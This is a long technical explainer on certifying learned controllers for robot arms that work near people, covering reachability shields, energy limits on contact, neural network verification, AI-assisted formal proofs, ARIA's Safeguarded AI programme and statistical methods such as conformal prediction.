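Suppose the arm moves straight toward a worker at 1 metre per second. Including the next 4-millisecond step, it needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. In 0.3 seconds, a person moving at up to 2 metres per second can cover 0.6 metres. The gap must therefore exceed

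2 × 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.75 metres

When the arm and the person are 0.8 metres apart, at least 5 centimetres would remain between them in the worst case, so the shield accepts the motion. At 0.7 metres, their reachable sets overlap by 5 centimetres, and the shield rejects it. The arm and the person can approach each other by at most 12 millimetres in the 4 milliseconds between checks, so the first rejection comes just below 0.75 metres, when the arm still has a failsafe trajectory from the previous check.

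The arm may stop only briefly after the shield rejects a motion, because the shield tries again in every cycle and a slower motion needs less room. If the arm moves slowly enough to stop within 0.1 seconds and 1 centimetre, it needs a gap of only 0.21 metres. Unlike the simple separation formula, the shield also checks the planned path against each part of the worker's body, so at 0.7 metres it would reject a motion toward the worker but allow one away from them.

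### Training with and without the shield

In 2022, Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation on a six-joint arm mounted on a table. The simulated person's movements came from a motion-capture recording of someone walking up to the table and working there with a wrench. In each episode, the agent had up to 100 actions to move the arm to a target while avoiding the person. They trained one agent with the shield and one without it.

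With random targets, the unshielded agent caused a dangerous collision in about 20 percent of episodes, while the shielded agent caused none. Both reached the target in about 65 percent of episodes by the end of training, though the unshielded agent learned slightly faster. In most of the shielded agent's failures, the person blocked the way to the target until time ran out. In about 10 percent of episodes, the person walked into the arm after it had stopped, which Thumm and Althoff count as a safe collision.

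In a second experiment, the person stood on the shortest path to the target. The unshielded agent collided in nearly every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes during the second half. The shielded agent learned to go around the person, but the unshielded agent never learned to reach the target, probably because each collision ended the episode and so it rarely explored the space beyond the person.

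The absence of collisions is what the proof predicts, so these experiments mainly test the program and the effect on learning. They can't test the assumptions about people, because the simulation supplied the person's position and the person did not react to the arm.

*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) summarises an earlier shield for learned controllers, *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard*, which computes reachable sets for a whole family of motions in advance and replaces an unsafe choice with the nearest safe one. According to Thumm and Althoff, it was designed and tested only for stationary obstacles.

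### Why constrained training is not a shield

A developer can also try to teach the agent to be safe. In constrained reinforcement learning, each unwanted event has a cost, and training looks for the behaviour that solves

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

where E is the average over episodes and d is a limit that the developer chooses. A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. It raises the weight λ while the average cost is above d and lowers it while the cost is below.

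This training lowers the expected number of violations but does not guarantee that there will be none. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) gives two reasons: nobody has proved anything about the learned behaviour, and most implementations set d above zero. Setting d to zero would not guarantee safety either, because training can only estimate the average from a limited number of episodes. If 1,000 episodes pass without a collision, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent (at 95 percent confidence). At that rate, a cell that makes 360 picks an hour would have about one collision an hour.

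A shield, by contrast, checks each motion before the arm executes it. But it needs a state known to be safe, and some tasks have none. The 2023 study includes a simulated task in which a small mobile robot must press the correct button among several, and the correct one changes over time. A robot resting on a button can suddenly be on the wrong one, so standing still is not safe, and Thumm and colleagues left the buttons out of the shield. A constrained agent, which also had the shield, pressed far fewer wrong buttons. Lowering the average number of errors may be enough when they are undesirable but not dangerous.

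### Making the shield intervene less often

The obvious way to keep an agent from triggering the shield too often is to subtract a penalty from its reward each time the shield intervenes. In one of the 2023 simulations, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect, while a penalty of 0.1 made the agent prioritize avoiding interventions above all else and perform much worse.

Thumm and colleagues instead checked the agent's whole proposal in advance. If it would probably trigger the failsafe trajectory, they changed it using one of two methods. Proactive replacement drew random alternatives until one passed the check. Proactive projection moved the target to a nearby point clear of the person. Safety does not depend on either method, because the shield still checks every step.

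Agents were trained to move a simulated six-joint arm, the Schunk LWA 4P, to a target near a person. Used alone, the shield intervened in 2.5 percent of the agent's steps. Replacement and projection each cut this to around 0.25 percent. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it only a little. A constrained agent, trained to keep interventions below a limit, failed to learn a useful behaviour even after an extensive search for better settings.

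All the agents in this task had the shield, so the comparison measures how often the arm had to brake, not how often it hit someone. The group also ran the agents on the real arm near a person but reported no measurements from those runs.

The shield then became part of *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024), a public test suite with eight simulated tasks in which an arm works near or with a person, a choice of seven robot models, and recorded human movements. Thumm and colleagues trained agents on six of the tasks. The agents solved reaching and pick-and-place. The best pick-and-place agent, which received extra reward for imitating a hand-written controller, succeeded almost every time. Agents did only moderately well at lifting a board with a person and handing a person an object. None of the methods solved taking an object from a person or stacking blocks with a person, so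 for these two tasks learning the skill is a bigger obstacle than proving safety.

### Allowing contact below an energy limit

A shield that forbids all contact with a moving arm also prevents the arm from handing someone a part. The 2024 test suite therefore includes a mode that slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second before any contact. Contact at that speed is gentle, but the arm takes 10 seconds to cover the last 5 centimetres.

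*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024; accepted by *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2026) replaces the fixed speed with limits on kinetic energy. The control cycle and the induction stay the same, but a motion now passes the check if, in every time interval, either no contact is possible or the arm's energy is below the limit for the body part it might touch.

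The limits depend on the shape of the tool and on whether the arm could clamp the body part against something. The table gives some of them in joules.

| Body part | Blunt tool | Edged tool, clamped | Edged tool, free to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Lower arm | 1.3 | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

Kinetic energy is half the mass times the speed squared. In one of the group's tests, the arm behaved at the point of contact like a mass of 4.26 kilograms. For that mass, the energy limits allow a blunt tool to touch a hand at about 0.48 metres per second. They allow an edged tool 0.42 metres per second if the hand can move away, but only 0.10 if it is clamped. At the usual reduced speed of 0.25 metres per second, the mass would have 0.13 joules of energy, more than six times the limit for an edge on a clamped hand. The shield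 is somewhat stricter than this calculation, because it counts the motion of all the links up to the point of contact.

Most of the gain in speed therefore depends on proving that clamping can't happen. The shield rules it out if any of these conditions holds:

- The person's reachable set does not extend to a wall, table or other fixed object near the arm.
- The gap between the arm and the object is wider than the body part.
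- Every point on the arm's link is moving away from the object.

It applies similar tests to two arm links that could close on a hand like scissors. If body parts could be touching, such as two hands on top of each other, it treats them as one thicker part.

To measure lost productivity, the group recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, in the workspace of a stopped robot. They then simulated how much of a fixed pick-and-place motion the arm would have completed beside these people, compared with an arm without safety measures. The figures below are for a blunt tool, and the last column applies under the paper's assumptions.

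| Method | Motion completed | Proof of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | yes |
| Never exceed 250 mm/s | 38.5% | no |
| Shield that forbids contact, as in 2022 | 59.2% | yes |
| Energy limits, assuming clamping is always possible | 82.3% | yes |
| Energy limits with the clamping test | 92.6% | yes |

On a real Schunk arm with a person working next to it, the new shield reached 93.7 percent and the contact-free one 55.9 percent. These results agree with the simulation, which is reassuring because the people in the recordings had no moving arm to react to. But the arm followed a preset path in both cases. The proof would also hold for a learned controller, but the efficiency might not, because a learned controller may move toward people more often.

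In the group's collision tests, the arm pressed four tool shapes against a certified force gauge set to imitate five body parts, five times each, and no measurement exceeded its limit. In a further 145 collisions with a pendulum, the pendulum always picked up less energy than the chosen threshold.

These tests support the limit on the initial impact. If the arm keeps pressing after it has clamped a hand, energy at impact is no longer the right measure, and the proof does not cover the continued pressing. In the experiments, a separate force sensor on the tool detected the contact and triggered a reaction within 100 milliseconds. An integrator would have to show that this reaction is reliable too.

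### What the proof assumes

The guarantee is only as good as the numbers that go into it. The worked example shows how much each one matters.

| Change to the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None (2 m/s, stop in 0.3 s and 0.15 m) | 0.75 m |
| The person moves at no more than 1.6 m/s | 0.63 m |
| Tracking may be wrong by 5 cm and 50 ms late | 0.90 m |
| Worn brakes need 0.4 s and 0.2 m | 1.00 m |
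| A hand moves at 3 m/s | 1.05 m |

The bound on human speed is the easiest assumption for a person to break. The 2022 paper uses 2 metres per second and the 2024 paper 1.6, and both cite the standard ISO 13855. At a gap of 0.7 metres, the arm may move under the lower bound but not the higher one. At 0.8 metres, the shield lets the arm move under either bound, but if a worker's hand darts forward at 3 metres per second, it meets the arm while the arm is still moving at about 0.27 metres per second. Braking makes the impact much milder, but the arm is not at rest as guaranteed. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) estimates a failure rate for a camera-based version of the shield, but the estimate does not include this risk because test motions faster than 2 metres per second were removed.

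The sensors must also detect every person. The shield can allow for a measurement error or delay of known size by enlarging the person's reachable set, but it cannot protect someone the sensors miss. In the 2024 experiments, a laboratory motion-tracking system supplied the positions. A factory would probably need a system that works without markers on workers' clothes, and such systems often rely on learned software. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an unfenced motor-assembly cell where a neural network detects people and objects in laser-scanner data, and the robot slows down or stops depending on how close they are. If a shield used such a network, the network would be in the informing role, and somebody would have to establish how wrong it can be. The camera-based version of the shield also assumes that exactly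 one person is present, and it has a single channel, so one hardware fault could disable it.

Known braking is a more manageable assumption because an engineer can measure how the arm brakes. The 2022 version relied on the arm following its planned trajectory exactly. Later versions allow deviation up to a limit, which someone has to determine for each arm with its heaviest load and check again as the brakes wear.

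When the shield determines whether contact is possible, it assumes the person can move at up to 1.6 metres per second in any direction, but when it calculates the energy of the impact, it assumes the person does not move into the arm and add to the speed of the collision. A hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms, the value in the draft of ISO 10218-2, carries 0.77 joules at 1.6 metres per second, which is already more than the 0.49 joules permitted for a blunt contact. Thumm and colleagues point out that most methods for limiting contact forces also assume the person does not add to the collision speed. This assumption is reasonable for a worker who knows where the arm is, but less so for one who turns around quickly.

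The limits are also uncertain. The limits for blunt tools come from the draft standard, but most of the limits for sharp tools come from experiments on substitutes for human skin, and the group notes that studies of pain and injury vary widely. The engineer also has to state in advance how sharp the tool can be. Since a learned controller may grip a casting with any edge outward, the safe choice is to assume a sharp edge at all times. This assumption made little difference in simulation, where the arm completed 92.5 percent of its motion with sharp tools, almost the same as with a blunt one.

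Finally, safety under the shield means only that the arm makes no contact with a person or that any contact stays below an energy limit. A hot casting in the gripper can still burn a worker after the arm has stopped as the proof requires.

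## Can the neural network, or the monitor's code, be proved correct?

With a safety filter, engineers don't have to prove anything about the task network. But the filter is itself software, and it sometimes contains its own neural network, such as the safe set that Lunardi and colleagues trained. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a program meets a written requirement for every permitted input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried. Engineers have verified ordinary code for decades, at great expense. Neural networks are harder to verify, and so far the method suits small networks that take a few numbers as input.

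### Bounds over a whole region of inputs

Once training ends, a network is a fixed formula. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple function. In many networks this function is ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Each layer of neurons passes its results to the next. To verify the network, a program must find guaranteed limits on the output for a whole region of inputs. For example, it might show that the commanded speed stays below 250 millimetres per second for every combination of joint angles the arm can reach.

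Two neurons are enough to show the difficulty. Take

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x anywhere between −1 and 1

and suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, bounds each neuron separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies in [0, 2], and the requirement remains unproved. Yet it is true, because y is just the distance of x from zero and really ranges over [0, 1]. The computed bound is valid but loose. It adds the first neuron's value at x = 1 to the second neuron's value at x = −1, and x cannot be both.

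Branching removes the error. If x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron is always zero, and if x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron is always zero. In both cases y lies in [0, 1], which is the true range and proves the requirement.

The verifier can also avoid the split here by bounding each neuron with a straight line in x instead of a number. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels and y ≤ 1 remains. For the lower bound, ReLU(x) is at least ax for any slope a from 0 to 1, and ReLU(−x) is at least −bx for any b in the same range. Equal slopes give the exact bound y ≥ 0, but a = 1 and b = 0 give only y ≥ −1. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN therefore tunes the slopes as it propagates these lines through all the layers, and it branches where the bounds are still too loose. *Bridging Control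 with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on applying it to control.

In a deep network the lines rarely cancel so neatly, and the verifier has to branch often. In the worst case, every neuron whose input can have either sign doubles the number of cases, so two layers of 256 ReLU neurons allow 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, combinations. In practice the verifier checks far fewer, because most neurons keep one sign within a small region of inputs and a good bound can settle many cases at once. But the computation needed to verify learned safe sets in this way still grows exponentially with the number of neurons, as Lunardi and colleagues point out. Their safe-set network also has two layers of 256 neurons, with a smooth function in place of ReLU.

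For a network that processes camera images, engineers have no exact definition of a hand in pixels to verify against, which is a bigger problem than the network's size. They can verify local robustness instead. They take one photograph in which the network found the hand and prove that it would still find the hand if no pixel changed by more than, say, one percent. This proof is useful against sensor noise, but it does not cover a glove in a new colour, which changes many pixels by far more than that.

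### From one command to a moving arm

A limit on a single command is little help in predicting where the arm will end up, because each command changes the state from which the network computes the next one. Let x now be the arm's position relative to its target, in metres, and suppose the network commands a step of −x/2 in every cycle, halving the remaining distance. If the arm starts within 1 metre of the target, the exact bounds on the network's output are −0.5 and 0.5.

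If the verifier adds that interval to the interval of starting positions, it obtains a next position between −1.5 and 1.5 metres, though the arm is really within 0.5 metres. The error compounds, and after ten cycles the computed range extends about 58 metres in each direction, while the arm is within a millimetre of its target. The result is useless for verifying the robot, even though the analysis of the network was exact.

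Tools for the closed loop (the network and the robot together) therefore track how the command depends on the position, as well as the range of each. This keeps the bounds much tighter, but the result still covers only a fixed number of cycles, and an eight-hour shift at 250 cycles per second has 7.2 million.

### Networks as certificates

A certificate avoids the long computation. It is a function of the state with a property that a verifier can check for one cycle at a time. The property then holds for every later cycle, by the same induction that safety filters rely on. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every cycle, so an arm that starts where V is at most 1 can never reach a state where V is larger than 1. Barrier certificates, which include the control barrier functions of safety filters, only need to show that the robot cannot cross from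 permitted states into forbidden ones, not that it approaches a target.

The two-neuron network above happens to be a Lyapunov function for the halving arm. It computes the distance from zero, and that distance halves in each cycle. For a real robot nobody can guess the function so easily, so developers train a neural network to be the certificate and then check it:

1. Training adjusts the certificate network until V falls at every state in a sample.
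2. The verifier divides the state space into boxes and tries to prove that V falls everywhere in each box.
3. If a proof fails, the verifier splits the box, or it finds a state at which V actually rises.
4. Any such state goes into the training sample, and the process starts again.

A mistake in training wastes time but doesn't compromise safety, because nobody relies on the certificate until the verifier has accepted it. Ammann argues in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that checking a certificate takes far less effort than finding one, so AI can do the search while the part that people must trust stays small.

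The check is hard to complete near the target. Suppose an arm halves its distance to the target at each step, V is that distance, and the verifier uses intervals to show that V falls. On a box from 0.1 to 0.18 metres, V is at least 0.1 before the step and at most 0.09 after it, so the proof succeeds. It fails on any box whose far edge is at least twice as far from the target as its near edge. Four boxes on each side of the target can therefore cover distances from 1 metre down to 10 centimetres, and ten can cover them down to 1 millimetre, but no finite number reaches zero. Verifiers usually exempt a small region around the target or handle it with a separate argument.

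A barrier condition also involves dh/dt, which depends on the slope of the certificate network, so the verifier has to bound that slope as well as the network's value. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies the straight-line method to this problem.

### How large a robot can the check handle?

The amount of computation depends on how many boxes the verifier needs, which depends on how tight its bounds are. Suppose a quantity must stay negative for x between −1 and 1, its value at the centre of each box is −0.01, and its slope is at most 10. The quantity could reach zero 0.001 away from the centre, so the boxes can be no wider than 0.002 and the verifier needs 1,000 of them. If the verifier also computes the slope at each centre, and the curvature is at most 10, it can use a straight-line approximation whose error grows only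 with the square of the distance from the centre. As long as that line never rises above −0.01, 23 boxes are enough.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses this effect. It derives bounds on the second and third derivatives of the certificate network and runs the branching on a graphics processor. This makes verification substantially faster than with cruder bounds or an ordinary processor. The certificates also hold under disturbances of limited size, which is necessary on a factory floor. The paper tests the method on six simulated systems.

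Better bounds reduce the number of boxes per variable, but not the number of variables. At 23 boxes per variable, an arm with four moving joints, which has eight variables, would need about 80 billion boxes, and a six-joint arm would need about 2 × 10¹⁶. Real verifiers need fewer boxes because they use large ones where the margin is large. Even so, according to the 2026 paper, the computation required grows rapidly with the number of state variables and can eventually make verification intractable.

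Learned safety certificates can cover more state variables if developers give up the proof. Lunardi and colleagues cite learned barrier functions for systems with up to 16 state variables, without any formal guarantee. Their own network covers eight variables in simulation, and they checked it by sampling. The computation needed to produce its training data grows exponentially with the number of variables, so for a full arm they learn the safe set for some of the joints and require the others to stay still. The learned set that has run on a real arm has no proof, unlike the certificates for simulated systems.

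This gap matters less for a factory arm than it may seem. Lunardi and colleagues observe that safety methods for robot arms often exploit features specific to arms, such as simple shapes for the links and the ability to brake. The SARA shield, for example, relies on the arm always being able to stop in time, which engineers can check without a learned certificate. Neural certificates are more useful where stopping is dangerous or loses too much production.

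A proof about a neural network applies to only one set of weights, so unlike with a safety filter, someone has to run the verifier again whenever the factory retrains the controller.

### A monitor with proved decisions

The program that decides when to stop the arm is much easier to verify than a network, because a person wrote its rules. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a monitor for people and robots working together, written in Lean 4. Lean is a programming language and a proof checker, so the proofs are about the same definitions that the computer runs. This removes a common weakness of formal verification, in which engineers prove a property of a design but programmers then make a mistake when coding it.

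The monitor receives six readings: the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether anyone is present, whether there is an emergency signal, and the robot's operating mode. It compares the measurements with four limits that the integrator sets and chooses the action as follows.

| Situation | Risk level | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody present, or a person at a safe distance, with speed and force normal | Safe | Continue |
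| Person within the warning distance, or speed too high | Warning | Reduce speed |
| Person within the stop distance, or contact force too high | Danger | Protective stop |
| Emergency signal | Emergency | Emergency stop |

If several conditions apply, the highest risk level wins. Additional violations can raise the level but never lower it.

Rashid's main theorems hold for every possible combination of readings and limits. They show that the monitor never chooses an action that the policy forbids at the current risk level, and that it lets the robot continue unhindered only when that level is "safe". They also show that the monitor always chooses the mildest action the policy permits, so it doesn't stop the arm when the policy permits slowing it down.

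The mathematics is simple, since a short list links only four risk levels to four actions. The proof is useful because it rules out programming errors, which are systematic faults. For example, an ordinary program might mistakenly lower the risk level when a second violation arrives while the first is still present, but Rashid's monitor cannot make this error.

However, the theorems do not prove that the readings are accurate or the limits safe. Suppose the stop distance is 0.75 metres, the warning distance is 1 metre, and a camera system reports a worker at 1.2 metres who is really at 0.6. The monitor would let the arm continue without violating the theorems. They would also hold if an integrator set the stop distance to 1 millimetre. Rashid leaves the choice of limits to whoever installs the system.

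The monitor also doesn't predict where the person will be when the arm has stopped. It checks each set of readings separately, so the chosen distances have to allow for the person's movement while the arm is stopping. Rashid ran the monitor on seven prepared scenarios and has not yet connected it to a robot or to live sensors. The SARA shield does much more geometric calculation in every cycle than the monitor, and a proof of its code would have to cover all of it, including rounding errors.

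### AI makes code proofs cheaper

Until recently, proofs about realistic programs were too expensive for most companies. The original proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took around 20 person-years. Ammann recounts that a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA put verified components such as seL4 into real systems, including a manned helicopter, and that they withstood sustained attacks by a test team.

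Language models now do much of the work of writing proofs. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that they suit this work because their mistakes do no harm. A proof checker, which is a small program, rejects any invalid step, and the model has to try again.

The following October, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the length of the proofs in its title.

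OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an automatic procedure that turned each of a set of existing fuzz tests into a formal requirement. Fuzz tests feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude then proved that each requirement held for all inputs up to 64 megabytes. The proof for a program of 18,000 processor instructions was about 600,000 lines long, or 33 per instruction. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

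Google DeepMind followed in November with a proof about the messaging protocol Signal. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaProof Code* that their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of checked proof for the machine code of Signal's standard software library. The proof covers more ambitious properties than the absence of crashes, including forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals the current keys still cannot read earlier messages.

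The checker checks the 6.5 million lines, so nobody has to read them. But the result also depends on about 26,000 further lines that state the requirements and describe how the processor behaves, and the checker cannot verify that those are right. A person guided the AI agent that wrote the requirements. A stop monitor is a much smaller program than a messaging library, so its requirements would probably fit on a few pages that an assessor could read in full.

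For a robot builder, then, proving the monitor's code correct is unlikely to remain the main obstacle for long. The builder must still choose what to prove and model the system the code runs on. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic's proofs concern whether a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A monitor that returned "continue" for every reading, even a dangerous one, would meet that requirement. The proofs also assume a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and a safety controller with a different processor and operating system would need its own model. They don't cover transistor failures, so the manufacturer still needs the second channel, the self-tests and the failure rates.

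### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this way of working from software to AI systems that act in the world, under the name "guaranteed safe AI". The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system will meet the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

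In the bin-picking cell, the world model would contain the arm's equations of motion, the braking data, the castings and a description of how workers can move. The specification might say that the moving arm never touches a person, or it might be probabilistic. Ammann's example is an upper limit on the chance of a harmful outcome compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. Ammann also describes certifying the combined behaviour of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, rather than a neural network alone. This arrangement is a safety filter.

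The SARA shield is thus a small instance of the same idea, with a hand-written world model of capsules and speed limits. Guaranteed safe AI is more ambitious because it aims to cover many kinds of system and to have AI help write the models and proofs.

The main public sponsor of this work has been the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which is backing its *Safeguarded AI* programme with £59 million until the end of 2027. In a 2024 tender notice, ARIA listed control systems for robots in human environments among the possible early uses, alongside energy systems and spaceflight. Its call for applications (ARIA, 2024) offered £5.4 million for a first phase and planned £8.4 million for a second. Nine teams started work, and the University of Oxford (2025), which leads two of the projects, named manufacturing among the sectors that might benefit.

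In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand that was to develop specialised machine-learning systems for the programme. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial AI models had advanced faster than expected and would soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped the second phase for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, and moved the programme's main effort to cybersecurity. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in actual use.

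Work on the theory continues, and ARIA lists 22 theory projects, including one on verifying neural networks and one on certificates for systems with random behaviour. ARIA's current industrial example is a planning tool, not a machine. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply-chain workers, built mathematical models of the processes and is now testing applications with industrial partners. Ammann's thesis still lists robots in human environments and industrial process control in a long appendix of possible applications.

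ARIA stopped before the second phase could try the approach on robots, so this is not evidence that it failed there. Dalrymple's stated reasons for starting with software were urgency and speed, as developers get feedback on software much faster than on physical systems. For factories, the effect is the same as a delay, because the largest programme of this kind will produce tools that robot makers might use, but probably no verified robot.

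### What is a proof about a model worth?

A theorem about a robot is a theorem about the world model. If the model assumes new brakes but the arm's brakes are worn, the arm can still hit a worker even though the theorem is true. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make a similar point about software in *The proof is in the spec*. They welcome AI-written proofs, which find real bugs, but argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is also optimistic about the method, but warns that people mean very different things by "formally verified" and that verified systems can still have bugs.

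Physical systems make this problem worse. A software proof can use a nearly exact model of the processor, because engineers designed the processor to follow a written set of instructions. A worker's arm and the oil film on a casting weren't designed to follow written rules, so models of them are less exact.

The same objection applies to every safeguard in use today. The standard separation distance, for example, also rests on a model of people and brakes. Factories accept it because the formula has only six quantities, an inspector can measure most of them, and a committee has agreed on the rest. Larger models are harder to check. To prove that the arm never touches a person while moving, an engineer needs little more than those six quantities and the arm's geometry. To prove that a learned grip never drops a casting on someone's foot, the engineer also needs the friction, weight distribution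 and gripper pad condition for every casting the robot will ever pick up. No inspector could check that model in the same way.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI accept that people must still trust the model and the specification. Ammann's answer is to focus human attention on these. If machines do the proving, people have time to audit the assumptions, using tools that search for edge cases and reveal hidden assumptions. The programme also calls for models that allow a range of behaviours where nobody can justify a single probability. A shield already does this when its model allows the worker to move in any direction up to a maximum speed. A runtime monitor can also check whether incoming observations still agree with the model and report when they do not.

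The runtime check helps more when the model goes wrong slowly. Brakes, for example, wear over months. If the control system measures the deceleration at every stop and takes the arm out of service when it falls below the assumed 4 m/s², the guarantee probably survives with a small margin for the last few stops. But if a worker reaches in faster than the model allows, the monitor may correctly detect this too late to prevent contact.

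## Can statistics certify a learned system that tracks people?

A shield's proof takes the worker's position as given, and in many factories that position would come from a neural network that reads camera images. Nobody can prove that such a network finds every hand, but engineers can measure its error rate and argue that the rate will be no higher in the factory. Making that argument is even harder than measuring the error rate, which is already expensive.

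### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose a safety function fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without such a failure is e^(−λt). With λ at one in a million and t at three million hours, this is e⁻³, or about 5 percent. Three million failure-free hours therefore give 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the upper limit of PL d. More generally, after t failure-free hours:

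λ < 3/t at 95 percent confidence, and λ < 4.6/t at 99 percent

One robot running day and night would need about 340 years to log the required hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each running 8,000 hours a year, would need four to five months, which is feasible for a large manufacturer. A single dangerous failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulate these hours and warn engineers against using the figures without checking that their conditions hold. One condition is that somebody notices every failure. This is difficult with a network that tracks people, because if it misses a hand while the robot arm is elsewhere, nobody is hurt and the accident log stays empty. To find such failures, someone has to compare the network's output with an independent record of where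 people were.

The log also has to distinguish missed people from false alarms. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that logs recording when software failed, but not how, can support dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Sorting the failures afterwards takes work. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking to determine whether it prevented an accident or was unnecessary.

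### When the model or the site changes

How often software fails depends on how often it receives troublesome inputs, so a record from one factory applies to another only if the inputs are distributed in the same way. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that a similar distribution is not enough. They describe software whose developer had assured the assessors that it did not depend on satellite positioning signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. Failure-free operation without a jammer nearby, however long, would not have revealed this dependence.

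An annex to the general safety standard IEC 61508 (IEC, 2000) allowed companies to add up operating hours from several sites if all the sites ran the same software version, used it in a similar way, and reported failures effectively. A retrained network is a new version, so under this rule its count restarts at zero. If a manufacturer with 1,000 robots retrains every three months, it never reaches three million hours with any one version.

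Discarding the whole test record seems wasteful when the new version or site is probably no worse than the old one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a way to reuse part of the record for self-driving cars. The assessor states how confident they are that the new conditions are no worse, and the method calculates the lowest confidence in the system's safety that is compatible with that belief and the test record. In the paper's example, when the assessor is 90 percent confident, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old conditions replace about 120 in the new ones. With 200 new scenarios, adding 1,000 old ones raises confidence in safety from 84 to 90 percent, but further old ones add little. The example changes only the season, not the car's software. The researchers leave software updates for future work, so the method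 does not yet help a factory that retrains its network.

### Conformal prediction

Counting failures treats the network as a sealed box. Conformal prediction makes use of its individual predictions, by placing a region around each one that contains the truth with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the most common version. For a network that predicts where a worker's hand will be in a fifth of a second, it works as follows:

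1. The developer trains the network on one part of the data and holds back the rest, say 99 examples.
2. For each held-back example, the developer measures the distance between the predicted and the actual position of the hand. These distances are the calibration scores.
3. The developer sorts the scores and picks the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the permitted error rate and n the number of scores. For α = 5 percent and n = 99, this is the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 6 centimetres.
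4. In use, the system draws a sphere with a radius of 6 centimetres around each new prediction.

The sphere contains the hand with a probability of at least 95 percent. The new prediction's error and the 99 calibration scores make 100 values. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95 percent chance of being among the 95 smallest. The guarantee holds for any network, but a bad one produces large errors and therefore large spheres.

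Exchangeability means that nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones, so shuffling them together would not change their joint probabilities. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this condition, but a factory can violate it in several ways.

The first problem is that people differ. Video frames of the same worker resemble each other, so ten thousand of them do not count as ten thousand independent examples. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for such grouped data that gives each of K calibration groups a weight of 1/(K + 1) and reserves the same weight for the unseen group, whose errors could be arbitrarily large. If the groups are people, one calibration person supports at most a 50 percent guarantee for a new person, and a 99.99 percent guarantee needs 9,999 people. Real coverage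 is probably much better, because people's bodies and movements have a lot in common, but conformal prediction alone does not establish this. The paper also extends the method to use the first few observations from a new group, which might let a robot cell adapt to a worker it has just begun to observe.

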